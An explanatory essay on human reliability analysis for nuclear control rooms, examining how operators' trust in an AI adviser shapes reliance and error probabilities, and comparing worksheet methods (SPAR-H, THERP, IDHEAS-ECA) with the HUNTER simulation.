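# Dynamic and simulation-based human reliability models of trust in automated advice

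## What human reliability analysis estimates, and where trust enters

Human reliability analysis (HRA) is the part of safety engineering that estimates how likely people are to fail at tasks in a technical system. Engineers developed much of it for nuclear power plants, where control room operators read instruments and follow written procedures. Operators may also receive automated advice (a diagnosis or recommendation from a machine), which they can follow or reject. How often they follow it depends partly on how much they trust the machine, and that trust can change with experience.

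Suppose a pipe connected to a reactor's cooling system starts to leak. Over the next half hour, an AI adviser gives the operator four recommendations. The first is to start a standby pump, and the water level recovers. The second is to isolate a damaged section of pipe, and the leak slows. The third is to cut back the emergency water injection, because one instrument shows the system nearly full. This recommendation is wrong, because the reading is misleading and the core still needs the water. The fourth, to open a second cooling path, is right. A safety analyst wants to know how likely the operator is to follow the third recommendation. The two good recommendations before it may strongly affect that likelihood. An operator who then discovers the mistake may reject the fourth recommendation.

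### From an operator's error to plant risk

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) set out the standard vocabulary in its 2013 *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking*. It defines HRA as a structured way to identify where people might fail and to estimate the probability of each failure from data, models or expert judgment. A human error probability (HEP) is the estimate for one defined task. It covers errors of omission, in which someone fails to take a required action, and errors of commission, in which someone takes a wrong or unnecessary one. Cutting back the injection in the example would be an error of commission.

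Human error probabilities (HEPs) are inputs to a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the calculation of accident probabilities for a whole plant. A PRA starts with an initiating event, such as a leak, and follows the combinations of equipment failure and human failure that could turn it into an accident. In an invented example, the leak occurs once in a hundred years, the automatic backup fails one time in ten, and the operator then fails with an HEP of 0.02. The accident frequency is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.02 per year, or once in 50,000 years. With an HEP of 0.1, it is once in 10,000 years. Analysts add up the frequencies of the sequences that end in damage to the reactor core to get the plant's core damage frequency, and some PRAs also calculate radioactive releases and their effects on people nearby.

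The NRC's *Good Practices for Implementing Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* (2005) gives an expected HEP range of about 0.0001 to 0.01 for routine work before an accident, such as restoring equipment after maintenance. For actions after an accident has begun, it recommends that a first, deliberately pessimistic estimate generally be no lower than 0.1.

Multiplying HEPs is safe only when the failures are independent. Three human failures at 0.01 each give a combined probability of one in a million, and the NRC warns analysts not to accept such a figure without checking whether one failure makes the next more likely. For routine work before an accident, the NRC suggests a probability of 0.1 to 0.5 for a second failure that depends strongly on the first. Conventional HRA can therefore already adjust for one task's effect on another, but only when the first task fails. The adjustment does not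 apply to the example, where two good recommendations are followed correctly.

Analysts adjust an HEP for performance shaping factors (PSFs), which are conditions that raise it, such as a complicated sequence of steps, or lower it, such as a clear written procedure. The NRC's PSFs for control-room actions include training, the clarity of instruments, available time, workload, stress and crew characteristics. Crew characteristics include operators' attitudes and biases, so trust fits naturally there. In *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026) treat trust as a separate PSF, alongside attention and task load, in a simulator study of drivers who take back control from an automated car.

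A PSF can enter the analysis in two ways. In a worksheet method, such as SPAR-H, the analyst rates the conditions of a task once and computes one HEP from the ratings. A dynamic HRA method simulates the operator and the plant together over time and recomputes performance as conditions change. If the simulated person, or virtual operator, is slow to start the standby pump, the water level is lower and stress is higher at the next decision, whereas the stress rating on a worksheet stays the same. Because many parts of the simulation involve chance, the analyst runs it many times (Monte Carlo simulation) and counts how often the operator fails. In *Rancor-HUNTER*, Ulrich, Boring and colleagues (2025) contrast such a virtual operator with static models that analysts build by expert estimation around a failure chosen in advance. Dynamic methods include HUNTER, which simulates an operator working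 through procedures, and IDAC, which simulates a crew whose mental state changes.

### Trust, reliance and self-confidence

*Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on trust between people and in machines, provides the field's usual definition of trust. Trust is "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the situation is uncertain and the individual is vulnerable. The agent may be a machine or another person. Both conditions matter, because an operator who could check every recommendation instantly and without effort would have little need to trust the adviser.

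Lee and See treat trust as an attitude, using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein in which beliefs lead to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. Reliance is a behaviour, the observable act of following the advice or leaving the task to the machine. A control-room log can record reliance, but a researcher has to ask about trust or infer it. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, because other influences also affect whether the attitude leads to the behaviour.

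An operator can trust automation without relying on it. Lee and See mention people who trust the automation and intend to use it but don't have time to engage it, or find that engaging it is more trouble than it is worth. If the adviser takes ninety seconds to produce a diagnosis and the operator must act within sixty, the operator will act alone, however much they trust the adviser.

Conversely, a person may have to rely on a system without trusting it highly, as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out in a review of experiments on AI-assisted decisions. For example, a fire has disabled half the instruments in a control room, and only the adviser still receives data from the damaged area. The operator saw the adviser misjudge a valve last month, but follows its recommendation with misgivings because nothing better is available. An analyst who inferred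 trust directly from the operator's actions would be wrong in both cases.

Self-confidence, the operator's belief in their own ability to do the task without the machine, also affects the choice. Two operators may both expect the adviser to be right nine times in ten, but one has practised this leak many times on a simulator and expects to do better alone, while the other has never seen it. The second has more reason to follow the advice, although their trust is the same. *Cognitive Modeling for Human-Automation Interaction*, a thesis that fitted a joint model of trust and self-confidence to data from 340 participants, found that decisions to rely on an autonomous system reflected the combination of trust and self-confidence. When both are low, neither option is attractive. Lee and See cite a driving study in which low trust in automated hazard signs, together with low self-confidence, increased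 drivers' workload. Workload is a PSF, so low trust could raise an HEP even when it doesn't change whether the operator follows the advice.

Calibration is the match between the operator's trust and the adviser's actual reliability. Trust that exceeds the machine's capabilities is overtrust, and trust that falls short of them is distrust. Lee and See give an example of each. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of their potential benefit. Operators of new nuclear reactors will mostly supervise automation. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), human factors psychologists at the NRC, warn in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation of nuclear plants* that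 overtrust and undertrust can both lead to errors or unnecessary interventions.

People who are disposed to trust automation do not necessarily overtrust it. Lee and See describe an experiment in which the automation's reliability stayed constant and people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. A questionnaire about general attitudes to machines may therefore be a poor guide to how well a person will judge a particular adviser.

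Trust that is well calibrated over a year can still be poorly calibrated for ten minutes. Lee and See use "temporal specificity" for how closely trust follows short-term changes in the automation's capability. In the leak, the adviser is dependable until an instrument misleads it. An operator whose trust has high temporal specificity becomes more cautious as soon as the readings start to disagree. With low temporal specificity, trust would stay at the level justified by the adviser's long-run record, which is too high for the third recommendation.

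### Four outcomes of advice

Each recommendation is either right or wrong, and the operator either follows or rejects it. Two of the four outcomes are errors.

| | Operator follows | Operator rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is right | Correct reliance | Error: under-reliance |
| Advice is wrong | Error: over-reliance | Correct rejection |

Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. To avoid both, a person has to tell good advice from bad case by case, and the rate at which they agree with the advice does not measure that ability. An operator who follows all four recommendations during the leak is right to follow three of them, but has not distinguished good advice from bad.

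*PSA Integration*, a page on a personal wiki about AI in nuclear safety, puts these four outcomes into an event tree, the branching diagram that a PRA uses to trace possible accidents. The wiki is a weak source, but the branching follows from the definitions. The page counts both correct outcomes as successes for the plant, which is too optimistic because an operator who rejects bad advice still has to find the right action, and one who accepts good advice may carry it out badly. The NRC tells analysts to consider failures of both diagnosis and execution for every action after an accident begins, and this applies here too.

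A little arithmetic shows why the two errors need separate probabilities. Let *r* be the probability that the advice is right, *u* the probability that the operator rejects right advice, and *v* the probability that the operator follows wrong advice. Then

P(error) = *r* × *u* + (1 − *r*) × *v*.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the adviser is right 95% of the time and that the operator rejects 4% of its right advice (*u*) and follows 50% of its wrong advice (*v*). Under-reliance then occurs in 3.8% of cases and over-reliance in 2.5%, a total of 6.3%. If a run of good recommendations raises the operator's trust, so that *u* falls to 1% and *v* rises to 80%, the total drops to about 5% but over-reliance rises to 4%. If rejecting good advice merely delays the response while following bad advice uncovers the core, the plant has become less safe, yet a single HEP for "mishandles the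 advice" would fall.

### The argument for simulating trust

A dynamic HRA model could include a trust state, a number that represents the virtual operator's current trust in the adviser. The program would update this number after each experience with the adviser. The argument for adding a trust state has four premises.

1. An operator's trust in the adviser changes during an event.
2. The change alters whether the operator relies on later advice.
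3. A worksheet cannot carry the change from one recommendation to the next.
4. Analysts can estimate the extra parameters well enough to improve the prediction of reliance.

The adviser's performance can change the operator's trust only if the operator finds out in time whether the advice was good. In the example, the water level recovers within minutes of the first recommendation, but the harm from cutting back the injection could take longer to appear, perhaps until after the adviser's next recommendation. Much of the older research cannot show how fast trust changes because most of it measured trust only once, with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment, according to *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021).

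The second premise needs more than a general association between trust and reliance. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) reports such an association. Its analysis excluded cases in which the user's own first decision already matched the AI's prediction, then grouped the rest by the user's last reported level of trust. Across these groups, trust correlated positively with over-reliance (0.50 to 0.78, depending on the task setting) and negatively with under-reliance (−0.74 to −0.90). Averaging within groups hides much of the variation between individual decisions, so these figures overstate how well trust would predict a single choice. They also don't show that a change in one operator's trust between the second and third recommendations changes how that operator responds to the third.

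An analyst can fill in a separate worksheet for each recommendation, with a different trust rating on each, but has to choose the ratings beforehand. By the fourth recommendation, each of the first three could have ended in any of the four outcomes, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 possible histories. A simulation instead calculates the trust state along whichever history occurs in a given run.

For that calculation, the analyst must supply at least a starting level of trust, the gain after good advice, the loss after bad advice, and a rule that turns trust into a probability of following the next recommendation. Extra parameters usually let a model fit past data more closely, whether or not they describe anything real about operators. Testing the fourth premise therefore requires checking whether the model predicts better than the worksheet for operators and events that were not used to fit it.

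## How worksheet methods handle an operator with automated advice

A fair test of a simulated trust state must compare it with a well-done worksheet analysis. SPAR-H (Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis) is a good method to start with because NRC analysts use it to assess events at operating plants, and the HUNTER simulation uses its factors, recalculating some of them automatically as an event unfolds.

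### One probability from eight ratings

The analyst first decides whether the operator's task involves diagnosis, action or both. Diagnosis covers all the mental work, from making sense of conflicting readings to simply deciding to act, and has a nominal HEP of 0.01. Action means carrying out the decision. Its nominal HEP is 0.001, based on error rates for simple acts such as pressing a button or turning a dial. *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) advises analysts to include both parts unless they can justify leaving one out, because operators rarely act without thinking first.

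The analyst then rates eight PSFs, and each rating has a multiplier. The 2005 SPAR-H manual gives these multipliers for diagnosis:

| Factor | Ratings and multipliers, from worst to best |
|---|---|
| Available time | Inadequate (failure certain), barely adequate 10, nominal 1, extra 0.1, expansive 0.01 |
| Stress | Extreme 5, high 2, nominal 1 |
| Complexity | High 5, moderate 2, nominal 1, obvious diagnosis 0.1 |
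| Experience and training | Low 10, nominal 1, high 0.5 |
| Procedures | Not available 50, incomplete 20, poor 5, nominal 1, diagnostic 0.5 |
| Interface | Missing or misleading 50, poor 10, nominal 1, good 0.5 |
| Fitness for duty | Unfit (failure certain), degraded 5, nominal 1 |
| Work processes | Poor 2, nominal 1, good 0.8 |

To get the HEP for diagnosis, the analyst multiplies the nominal value by all eight multipliers. The analyst does the same for action, where a few of the multipliers differ, and adds the two HEPs. If the sum is large, the analyst also subtracts the product of the two HEPs so that the total cannot exceed 1.

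In the third recommendation during the leak, the adviser wrongly tells the operator to cut back the emergency injection. The failure event is that the operator does not keep enough water flowing to the core. Stress is high because the plant is under threat, and complexity is moderate because one instrument disagrees with the others. With everything else nominal, the diagnosis HEP is 0.01 × 2 × 2 = 0.04. Only stress affects the action HEP, which is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002. The total is about 0.042.

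That calculation leaves out the automated adviser. SPAR-H's interface factor includes the adequacy of computer software, so an analyst could account for the adviser under that factor and could justify any of four ratings.

| Interface rating | Reason for choosing it | Total HEP |
|---|---|---|
| Good | The adviser puts useful information where the operator can see it | 0.022 |
| Nominal | The adviser makes no important difference | 0.042 |
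| Poor | The operator finds its recommendations hard to interpret | 0.40 |
| Missing or misleading | The adviser is wrong on this occasion | 0.67 |

The highest figure needs a correction. A misleading interface brings the product of the multipliers to 200, and 0.01 × 200 = 2, which is not a probability. SPAR-H replaces simple multiplication with

HEP = (*N* × *F*) / (*N* × (*F* − 1) + 1),

where *N* is the nominal HEP and *F* is the product of the multipliers. This amounts to multiplying the odds of failure instead of the probability. Odds of 1 to 99 become 200 to 99, which is a probability of 0.67.

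Whaley and colleagues apply the correction when the HEP would otherwise exceed 1, while the 2005 manual applies it whenever three or more factors are worse than nominal. Under the manual's rule, the "poor" rating also needs correcting, which lowers its HEP from 0.40 to 0.29. The choice of rating changes the result by a factor of 30, far more than the choice between the two rules does.

SPAR-H does not rate the operator's trust separately, but some of its other ratings partly cover it. It rates an interface as missing or misleading, with a multiplier of 50, if an instrument has been so unreliable that operators ignore it even when it is correct, which is in effect distrust. Overconfidence comes under fitness for duty, alongside fatigue and illness. But SPAR-H has no rule for how many false readings make operators start ignoring an instrument, or how many correct ones restore their trust.

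### What passes from one action to the next

Each worksheet produces an HEP for one failure event. To connect failures, SPAR-H takes five levels of dependence from THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, which Swain and Guttmann published in 1983 for nuclear control rooms. Let *N* now be the HEP of a task considered alone. If the operator has already failed at the previous task, the HEP becomes:

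| Dependence | Formula | HEP if *N* = 0.042 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | *N* | 0.042 |
| Low | (1 + 19*N*) / 20 | 0.090 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*N*) / 7 | 0.18 |
| High | (1 + *N*) / 2 | 0.52 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

The dependence level usually affects the HEP more than *N* does. Even for a task that operators almost never get wrong, high dependence gives an HEP of at least 0.5.

The analyst chooses the level of dependence from a lookup table in the SPAR-H manual, based on whether the same crew performs both tasks, whether the tasks are close together in time and place, and whether the crew receives new cues in between. In the leak, the same operator handles the third and fourth recommendations at the same desk within minutes. The table gives complete dependence, which, taken literally, means that an operator who mishandles the third recommendation is certain to mishandle the fourth.

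Whaley and colleagues tell analysts not to feel bound by the table. They say dependence between failure events arises when operators form a mistaken picture of the situation and keep it. Misleading feedback or a refusal to believe correct indications can keep that picture in place, while new information that corrects it breaks the dependence. They expect most pairs of failure events to be independent, and want analysts to find a psychological reason before claiming dependence.

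This is a sensible account of an operator who still believes that the reactor is full of water, but it works badly for one who finds out that the adviser was wrong. The discovery corrects the operator's mistaken picture, so the analyst sets dependence to zero and the HEP for the fourth recommendation returns to 0.042. The fourth recommendation is right, but the operator now has the most reason to doubt the adviser. That loss of trust would link the two tasks, yet the guidance treats them as independent.

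THERP also has formulas for a task that follows a success, and they mirror the ones in the table. Under high dependence, success at one task cuts the HEP of the next to *N*/2, here from 0.042 to 0.021. But the operator in the leak handles the first two recommendations correctly by following them, and may therefore be more likely to follow the third, which is wrong. No THERP level produces that effect, because in every formula success either lowers the chance of later failure or leaves it unchanged. Whaley and colleagues use a definition of dependence broad enough to include an earlier success that raises a later HEP, but they give no formula for it.

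The link carries forward the operator's failure and the analyst's judgement of how much that failure matters. It does not record whether the operator followed bad advice or rejected good advice, or how often the adviser had been right before.

### Where an AI adviser could go

The adviser could also have gone under a factor other than the interface. Skogstad, Boring and Hayes (2024), in *Challenges in Applying Human Reliability Analysis in Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence*, consider treating an AI system as part of the interface, as a source of task complexity, or as something operators need training to use. It could go under teamwork if people came to regard it more as a colleague than as software, which the paper describes as science fiction for now. Petro-HRA, a method for the oil and gas industry, has a teamwork factor. SPAR-H doesn't, and covers crew dynamics under work processes.

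The human error probability (HEP) depends on which factor the analyst chooses to represent a problem. Suppose operators have a poor understanding of what the adviser can do, and everything else about the task is nominal. If the analyst attributes the problem to low training or a poor interface, the multiplier is 10 and the diagnosis HEP is 0.1. If the analyst attributes it to moderate complexity or poor work processes, the multiplier is 2 and the HEP is 0.02. SPAR-H guidance warns against counting one influence twice, so the analyst can't be cautious by giving a poor rating to every factor that seems relevant.

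Skogstad and colleagues regard finding a place for AI as perhaps the easiest of the problems they discuss. They are more worried about the existing numerical values, which nobody set with AI in mind. The history of SPAR-H's multipliers supports this concern. Boring and Blackman's *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers* (2007) traced the values to sources such as THERP, with expert judgement filling the gaps. A multiplier of 10 for a poor interface therefore owes a good deal to control rooms of the early 1980s. Their badly labelled switches were easy to recognise as poor design, whereas an adviser that gives fluent but mistaken explanations may look like an excellent interface.

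An adviser that learns changes after the analyst has rated it, so the ratings can soon be out of date. The paper also warns that analysts may be too optimistic about people who rarely act but must still take over when needed, a problem that grows if over-reliance builds up slowly as the AI improves.

The paper bases these reasoned doubts on professional experience and interviews. It contains no experiment showing that SPAR-H's multipliers give wrong HEPs for AI advice. Still, Boring co-wrote the SPAR-H guidance and the history of its multipliers, and knows where the numbers came from. Boring also helped develop HUNTER, which may explain some of the paper's interest in dynamic methods as an alternative. For analysts who stay with static HRA, the paper's preferred solution is a new set of task types and factors designed for AI.

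### A newer worksheet: IDHEAS-ECA

The NRC's newer method, the *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* (2022), partly meets these objections, though its developers did not design it around AI. The analyst writes a narrative and a timeline of the event before rating anything, then identifies the critical tasks, those the operator must get right for the whole action to succeed. A critical task can fail in up to five ways: through failures of detection, understanding, decisionmaking, execution, or coordination between teams.

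This separates errors that SPAR-H would group under diagnosis. An operator who relies on the adviser might never look at the second water-level instrument, which is a failure of detection. Another might see both instruments and accept the adviser's explanation of why they differ, which is a failure of understanding. A third might suspect the adviser is wrong but defer to it anyway, which is a failure of decisionmaking. The remedies differ too, since a better display could help an operator who overlooked the instrument but would do little for one who saw it and deferred.

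The analyst chooses from 20 influencing factors. A wrong recommendation fits most naturally under the availability and reliability of information. If operators cannot tell how the adviser works, the analyst can lower the rating for the transparency of systems and instruments. The list also includes interface, training and teamwork, but trust is not a separate factor. Coordination between teams applies only to separate groups, such as the control room and workers in the plant, so it probably would not cover an adviser on the operator's own desk.

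In IDHEAS-ECA, three factors (information, scenario familiarity and task complexity) set a base HEP for each way of failing. The other 17 modify it, and their effects add up, whereas in SPAR-H they multiply. Two modifying factors with a weight of 5 each therefore raise the base HEP by a factor of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9 instead of 25. The NRC concedes that adding may give a poor estimate when factors interact. A separate NRC project evaluated the basis for adding the effects through a literature review and interviews with developers of HRA methods.

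The overall HEP has two parts:

P = 1 − (1 − P<sub>c</sub>)(1 − P<sub>t</sub>).

P<sub>c</sub> is the probability of a cognitive failure when there is enough time, and P<sub>t</sub> is the probability that the operator needs more time than the event allows. Low trust can raise P<sub>t</sub>, because an operator who distrusts the adviser may check every recommendation against the instruments, which takes longer. In an invented example, P<sub>c</sub> stays at 0.03 while the extra checking raises P<sub>t</sub> from 0.01 to 0.10. The overall HEP then rises from 0.04 to 0.13, although the operator's judgement is as good as before.

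The process covers one failure event at a time. When an event sequence contains several, the analyst uses separate guidance on how one failure affects the next, so a run of good advice is again hard to represent. There is also little evidence about the method's accuracy. In a 2019 workshop, six analysts used its software to calculate HEPs for work with portable emergency equipment. They skipped the narrative and task analysis, and the NRC says the exercise neither verified nor validated the method.

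### One system or two

All these methods centre on the operator and treat the adviser as one of the operator's circumstances. In *AI and Operational Boundaries*, Bye (2026) asks whether analysts can still assess the AI by itself and use traditional HRA for the human, or whether they should analyse the two as one system. Bye leans towards keeping the existing methods, arguing that HRA is concerned with the human's role in relation to the technology, whatever that technology is, and that most modern methods already start from the human. Bye also tentatively doubts that AI will bring failure modes that ordinary automation does not.

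The adviser and the operator can be analysed separately, but only if the analyst combines the results correctly. Suppose the adviser is wrong 5% of the time, and an operator working alone would mishandle the injection with a probability of 0.042. Multiplying the two gives 0.0021, or about one failure in 500, but this assumes that the two errors are independent. In the leak, the same faulty instrument misleads the adviser and may mislead the operator, who also receives a confident but wrong recommendation. If operators follow half of the adviser's wrong recommendations, the true figure is 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, twelve times as high. The human analysis therefore has to estimate how often operators fail *when the advice is wrong*, which requires knowing how the adviser goes wrong and what the operator can see when it does.

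Bye distinguishes an AI system's trustworthiness, which is a property of the system, from trust, which is the user's attitude. Engineers often say "trust" when they mean trustworthiness. Testing the adviser can establish how often it is wrong, but not how often operators will believe its wrong advice.

An operator also cannot make up for a mediocre adviser. Bye observes that AI engineers may be satisfied with correct answers 94% of the time, while nuclear process control works with failure rates of around one in a million. To reach that level with an adviser that is wrong 6% of the time, operators could follow its wrong advice no more than about once in 60,000 times. That rate is below the range of 0.0001 to 0.1 that Whaley and colleagues expect for HEPs in actions after an accident begins, and only slightly above 0.00001, the lowest value they suggest an analyst give any single task. The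 plant would need automatic safety systems that work whatever the adviser recommends, and Bye would base the safety claim on those systems where possible.

### How far a careful analyst can get

A defender of worksheets could accept most of these criticisms but reply that they apply to careless analysis. Instead of using a single failure event for "mishandles the advice", the analyst can define one event for rejecting correct advice and another for following wrong advice. The analyst can then give each event its own worksheet and connect it to its own consequences in the PRA, so that a fall in the probability of one error doesn't hide a rise in the other.

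Trust can vary between scenarios in the same way. The analyst prepares one worksheet for a wrong recommendation that follows two good ones, and another for a wrong recommendation that follows a known mistake. SPAR-H already links actions through shared ratings. If poor training affects several actions, Whaley and colleagues have the analyst mark training down on each of them, and they count the shared rating as an explicit way of representing dependence. A shared trust rating could also represent dependence, once someone had worked out its multipliers.

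Instead of adding new multipliers, an analyst could use THERP's dependence formulas, treating the adviser's mistake as the first failure and the operator's acceptance of it as the second, with trust determining the level of dependence. With *N* = 0.042, an operator with little trust in the adviser (low dependence) would follow the wrong recommendation 9% of the time, and one with high trust (high dependence) 52% of the time. SPAR-H guidance hints at this idea in its advice on a second person who checks an operator's work. The checker is likely to miss the same error if the two know and trust each other and the checker does not use a form. However, Swain and Guttmann wrote the THERP formulas for people, and extending them to a machine would need testing.

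The analyst also may not need to treat the 64 possible histories before the fourth recommendation separately, because many probably leave the operator in much the same frame of mind. The analyst might sort them into three groups: the operator knows of no mistake by the adviser, has just discovered one, or discovered one earlier and has seen good advice since. Two kinds of error in each group would give six HEPs, and a reviewer could check every rating in an afternoon.

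The strongest argument for static methods is that the analyst may not need to estimate trust. If 12 out of 20 crews in a training simulator follow a wrong recommendation after two good ones, the HEP for that situation is about 0.6, and the analyst can enter it directly into the PRA. A simulation that used a trust state to reach the same 0.6 would only add several uncertain parameters. The trust state becomes useful when the analyst needs an HEP for a history of advice that no crew has experienced.

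Sorting the histories is difficult, however, because the analyst has to decide whether a wrong recommendation followed by two good ones leaves the operator as wary as a good one, a wrong one and another good one. Either answer assumes something about how fast trust recovers, and an analyst using a worksheet can easily leave that assumption unstated.

Timing is even harder to handle. Whether the operator learns of the third mistake before the fourth recommendation arrives depends on how quickly the water level falls, which in turn depends on how far and how long ago the operator cut the injection. The analyst can add branches for early and late discovery but needs probabilities for them, and the obvious source is a simulation of the plant that includes an operator.

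## HUNTER: a simulated operator working through procedures

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory developed HUNTER, which simulates a nuclear plant together with its operator. *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER 3.0) User Guide* (Boring, Lew and colleagues, 2024) describes it as essentially an automation system for a plant simulator, except that its performance can be imperfect. A "unimodel" is a deliberately simple model of human thinking. HUNTER's virtual operator follows written procedures, takes a realistic amount of time over each step and sometimes gets a step wrong.

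### Three modules and a scheduler

The individual module represents the operator and holds the PSFs, such as stress and fatigue. The task module holds the procedures. The environment module represents the plant, usually with a simulator that calculates temperatures, pressures and water levels from moment to moment. These modules finish their calculations at different speeds, so a scheduler synchronizes them. It also stops runs that have failed and starts new ones.

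In version 3.0 the environment module is Rancor, a simplified simulator of a pressurised water reactor. Rancor has far fewer plant parameters than a full training simulator, which may have 100,000, and it can run much faster than real time. People can operate it too, and Ulrich and colleagues report that newcomers produce useful data after half an hour's training. Human participants and the virtual operator can work from the same procedure files, so researchers can compare them on the same task.

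### One step from start to finish

Emergency procedures at many nuclear plants have two columns. The left column lists what the operator should check or do, and the right column, headed "Response Not Obtained", lists what to do if the left-hand instruction cannot be met. *The HUNTER Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis Tool* (Ulrich, Boring and colleagues, 2022) uses step 16 of a reactor shutdown procedure as an example. The operator checks that pressure in the containment building has stayed below 10 pounds per square inch. If it has not, the operator verifies that the containment spray has started and stops all the reactor coolant pumps.

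Before the simulation runs, the analyst assigns each step one or two primitives, which are basic activities such as checking an indicator or operating a control. The scheme, GOMS-HRA, adapts a method from research on computer use that predicts how long routine work takes by adding up the times of keystrokes and mouse movements. Each primitive has a time distribution and a nominal HEP. Boring, Mandelli and colleagues (2016), in *Integration of Human Reliability Analysis Models into the Simulation-Based Framework*, give these values for the control room:

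| Primitive | Average time (seconds) | Range of the middle 90% | Nominal HEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operate a control | 19 | 1.3 to 65 | 0.001 |
| Check an indicator | 11 | 2.4 to 30 | 0.001 |
| Obtain information | 10 | 3.1 to 22 | 0.001 |
| Set a value | 34 | 3.0 to 116 | 0.001 |
| Give an instruction | 16 | 3.4 to 41 | 0.003 |
| Receive an instruction | 11 | 1.5 to 32 | 0.001 |
| Decide, using a procedure | 51 | 2.6 to 153 | 0.001 |
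| Decide, without a procedure | no data | no data | 0.01 |

The times come from 283 logged observations of operators in five turbine-control scenarios. Only nine were decisions using a procedure, and none were decisions without one. The decision primitives, which matter most for an operator with an automated adviser, therefore have the weakest data. The HEPs are approximations based on THERP, and the 2016 report describes them as strictly preliminary.

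When the scheduler reaches step 16, the software goes through this cycle:

1. It gets the containment pressure from the plant model, which in the example is 11.2 psi.
2. It compares the pressure with the criterion in the procedure. Because 11.2 is not below 10, the next instruction will come from the right-hand column.
3. It draws a random time for checking an indicator and adjusts it for the PSFs. The result is 44.3 seconds.
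4. It multiplies the nominal HEP by the PSF multipliers. With a nominal HEP of 0.01, a stress multiplier of 10 and an available-time multiplier of 0.5, the HEP is 0.05.
5. It determines whether the operator has made an error.
6. It advances the plant model by 44.3 seconds and moves to the next instruction.

The numbers are only illustrative. They differ from the 2016 values, and the paper's diagram shows a final HEP of 0.8, which does not follow from its multipliers.

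High containment pressure sends the operator to the right-hand column even without a human error. The 2022 software determined errors by comparing the human error probability with a threshold the analyst had set, whereas version 3.0 samples errors at random. After an error, the 2022 software could either repeat the step, which took extra time, or act as if the plant had failed the check. With the second option, an error at a true pressure of 8 psi would make the operator stop the coolant pumps unnecessarily.

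Ulrich and colleagues call this treatment of error quite simplistic. They suggest that the virtual operator could instead read a wrong value and then apply the procedure to it. That would suit automated advice better, because an adviser that misreports the water level could mislead an operator who follows the procedure correctly.

### PSFs that change during a run

HUNTER takes its eight PSFs from SPAR-H. In a companion paper also called *The HUNTER Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis Tool*, Park, Boring and colleagues (2022) let the analyst set each PSF by hand, as on a worksheet, or have the software calculate three of them (stress, fitness for duty and available time) during the run. By 2025 an analyst could also set a PSF to change when plant parameters reached a chosen combination of values.

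To work out the available time, the software runs the plant model ahead with no operator to find when the plant would fail, then subtracts the time already used. It compares the remainder with the time the task needs. A decision gets a multiplier of 0.01 if the remaining time is more than 30 minutes and more than twice the time needed, and a multiplier of 1 if it is 30 minutes or less.

In one example, the plant fails after 3,000 seconds and the decision takes 50 seconds. The multiplier is 0.01 for an operator who starts deciding at 1,100 seconds and 1 for an operator who starts at 1,200 seconds. Starting 100 seconds later raises the HEP a hundredfold, although the operator still has 36 times as long as the decision takes. An analyst with a worksheet could notice that this makes little sense, but the software applies the boundary automatically in every run.

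Fitness for duty follows a curve that Park and colleagues fitted to accident statistics by hours on shift. The first version of HUNTER also calculated complexity from plant conditions during a station blackout, in which a plant loses its alternating-current power. Boring, Ulrich and colleagues (2022), in the overview paper of the same series, give the equation, which with rounded coefficients is

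Complexity = 1.65 + 1.27 × (*G* + *D* + *B*) − 0.00025 × temperature − 0.00507 × power.

*G*, *D* and *B* equal 1 if the plant has lost grid power, its diesel generators or its batteries, and 0 otherwise. Each loss therefore adds about 1.27 to the complexity multiplier. The calculation needs no analyst during the run, but it applies only to blackouts. It has no term for a leak or for a conflict between an instrument and an adviser.

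### From many runs to one probability

Each run draws different times and errors, so some runs succeed and others fail. Ulrich and colleagues list three ways to fail: a plant parameter such as core temperature passes its limit, the operator exceeds the allowed time, or the procedure ends before the plant reaches the intended state. If 40 of 2,000 runs fail, the estimated HEP for the whole task is 0.02. Rancor's speed matters because estimating the probability of rare failures takes many more runs. With a true HEP of 0.001, a set of 500 runs would contain 0.5 failures on average.

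Counting failed runs also avoids the problem of combining the HEPs of individual steps. A PRA needs the probability that the operator fails at a whole task, such as keeping the core covered with water, and Boring and colleagues concede that nobody clearly understands how to derive that from the HEPs of the steps. Twenty steps with an HEP of 0.001 each give a failure probability of about 0.02 if any single error makes the task fail. The probability is much lower if the operator usually has time to correct the error, and a simulation can estimate how often that happens.

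The result then depends on how realistically the virtual operator recovers. In version 3.0, if the reactor shuts down before the operator has latched the turbine (made it ready to take steam), the virtual operator doesn't go back and try again, though a person would.

### Why the operator and plant must run together

In the 2024 guide, Boring and colleagues summarise the relation between operator and plant in two equations:

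*h*<sub>t+1</sub> = *h*(*h*<sub>t</sub> ; *s*<sub>t</sub>)

*s*<sub>t+1</sub> = *s*(*s*<sub>t</sub> ; *h*<sub>t</sub>)

Here *h*<sub>t</sub> is what the operator does at time *t*, and *s*<sub>t</sub> is the state of the plant. The operator's next action depends on the current action and the state of the plant, and the plant's next state depends on its current state and the operator's action, so an analyst cannot calculate all the operator's actions before calculating the plant's response. In the leak, for example, the operator cuts back the emergency injection, the water level falls, an alarm sounds, and the operator responds to the alarm.

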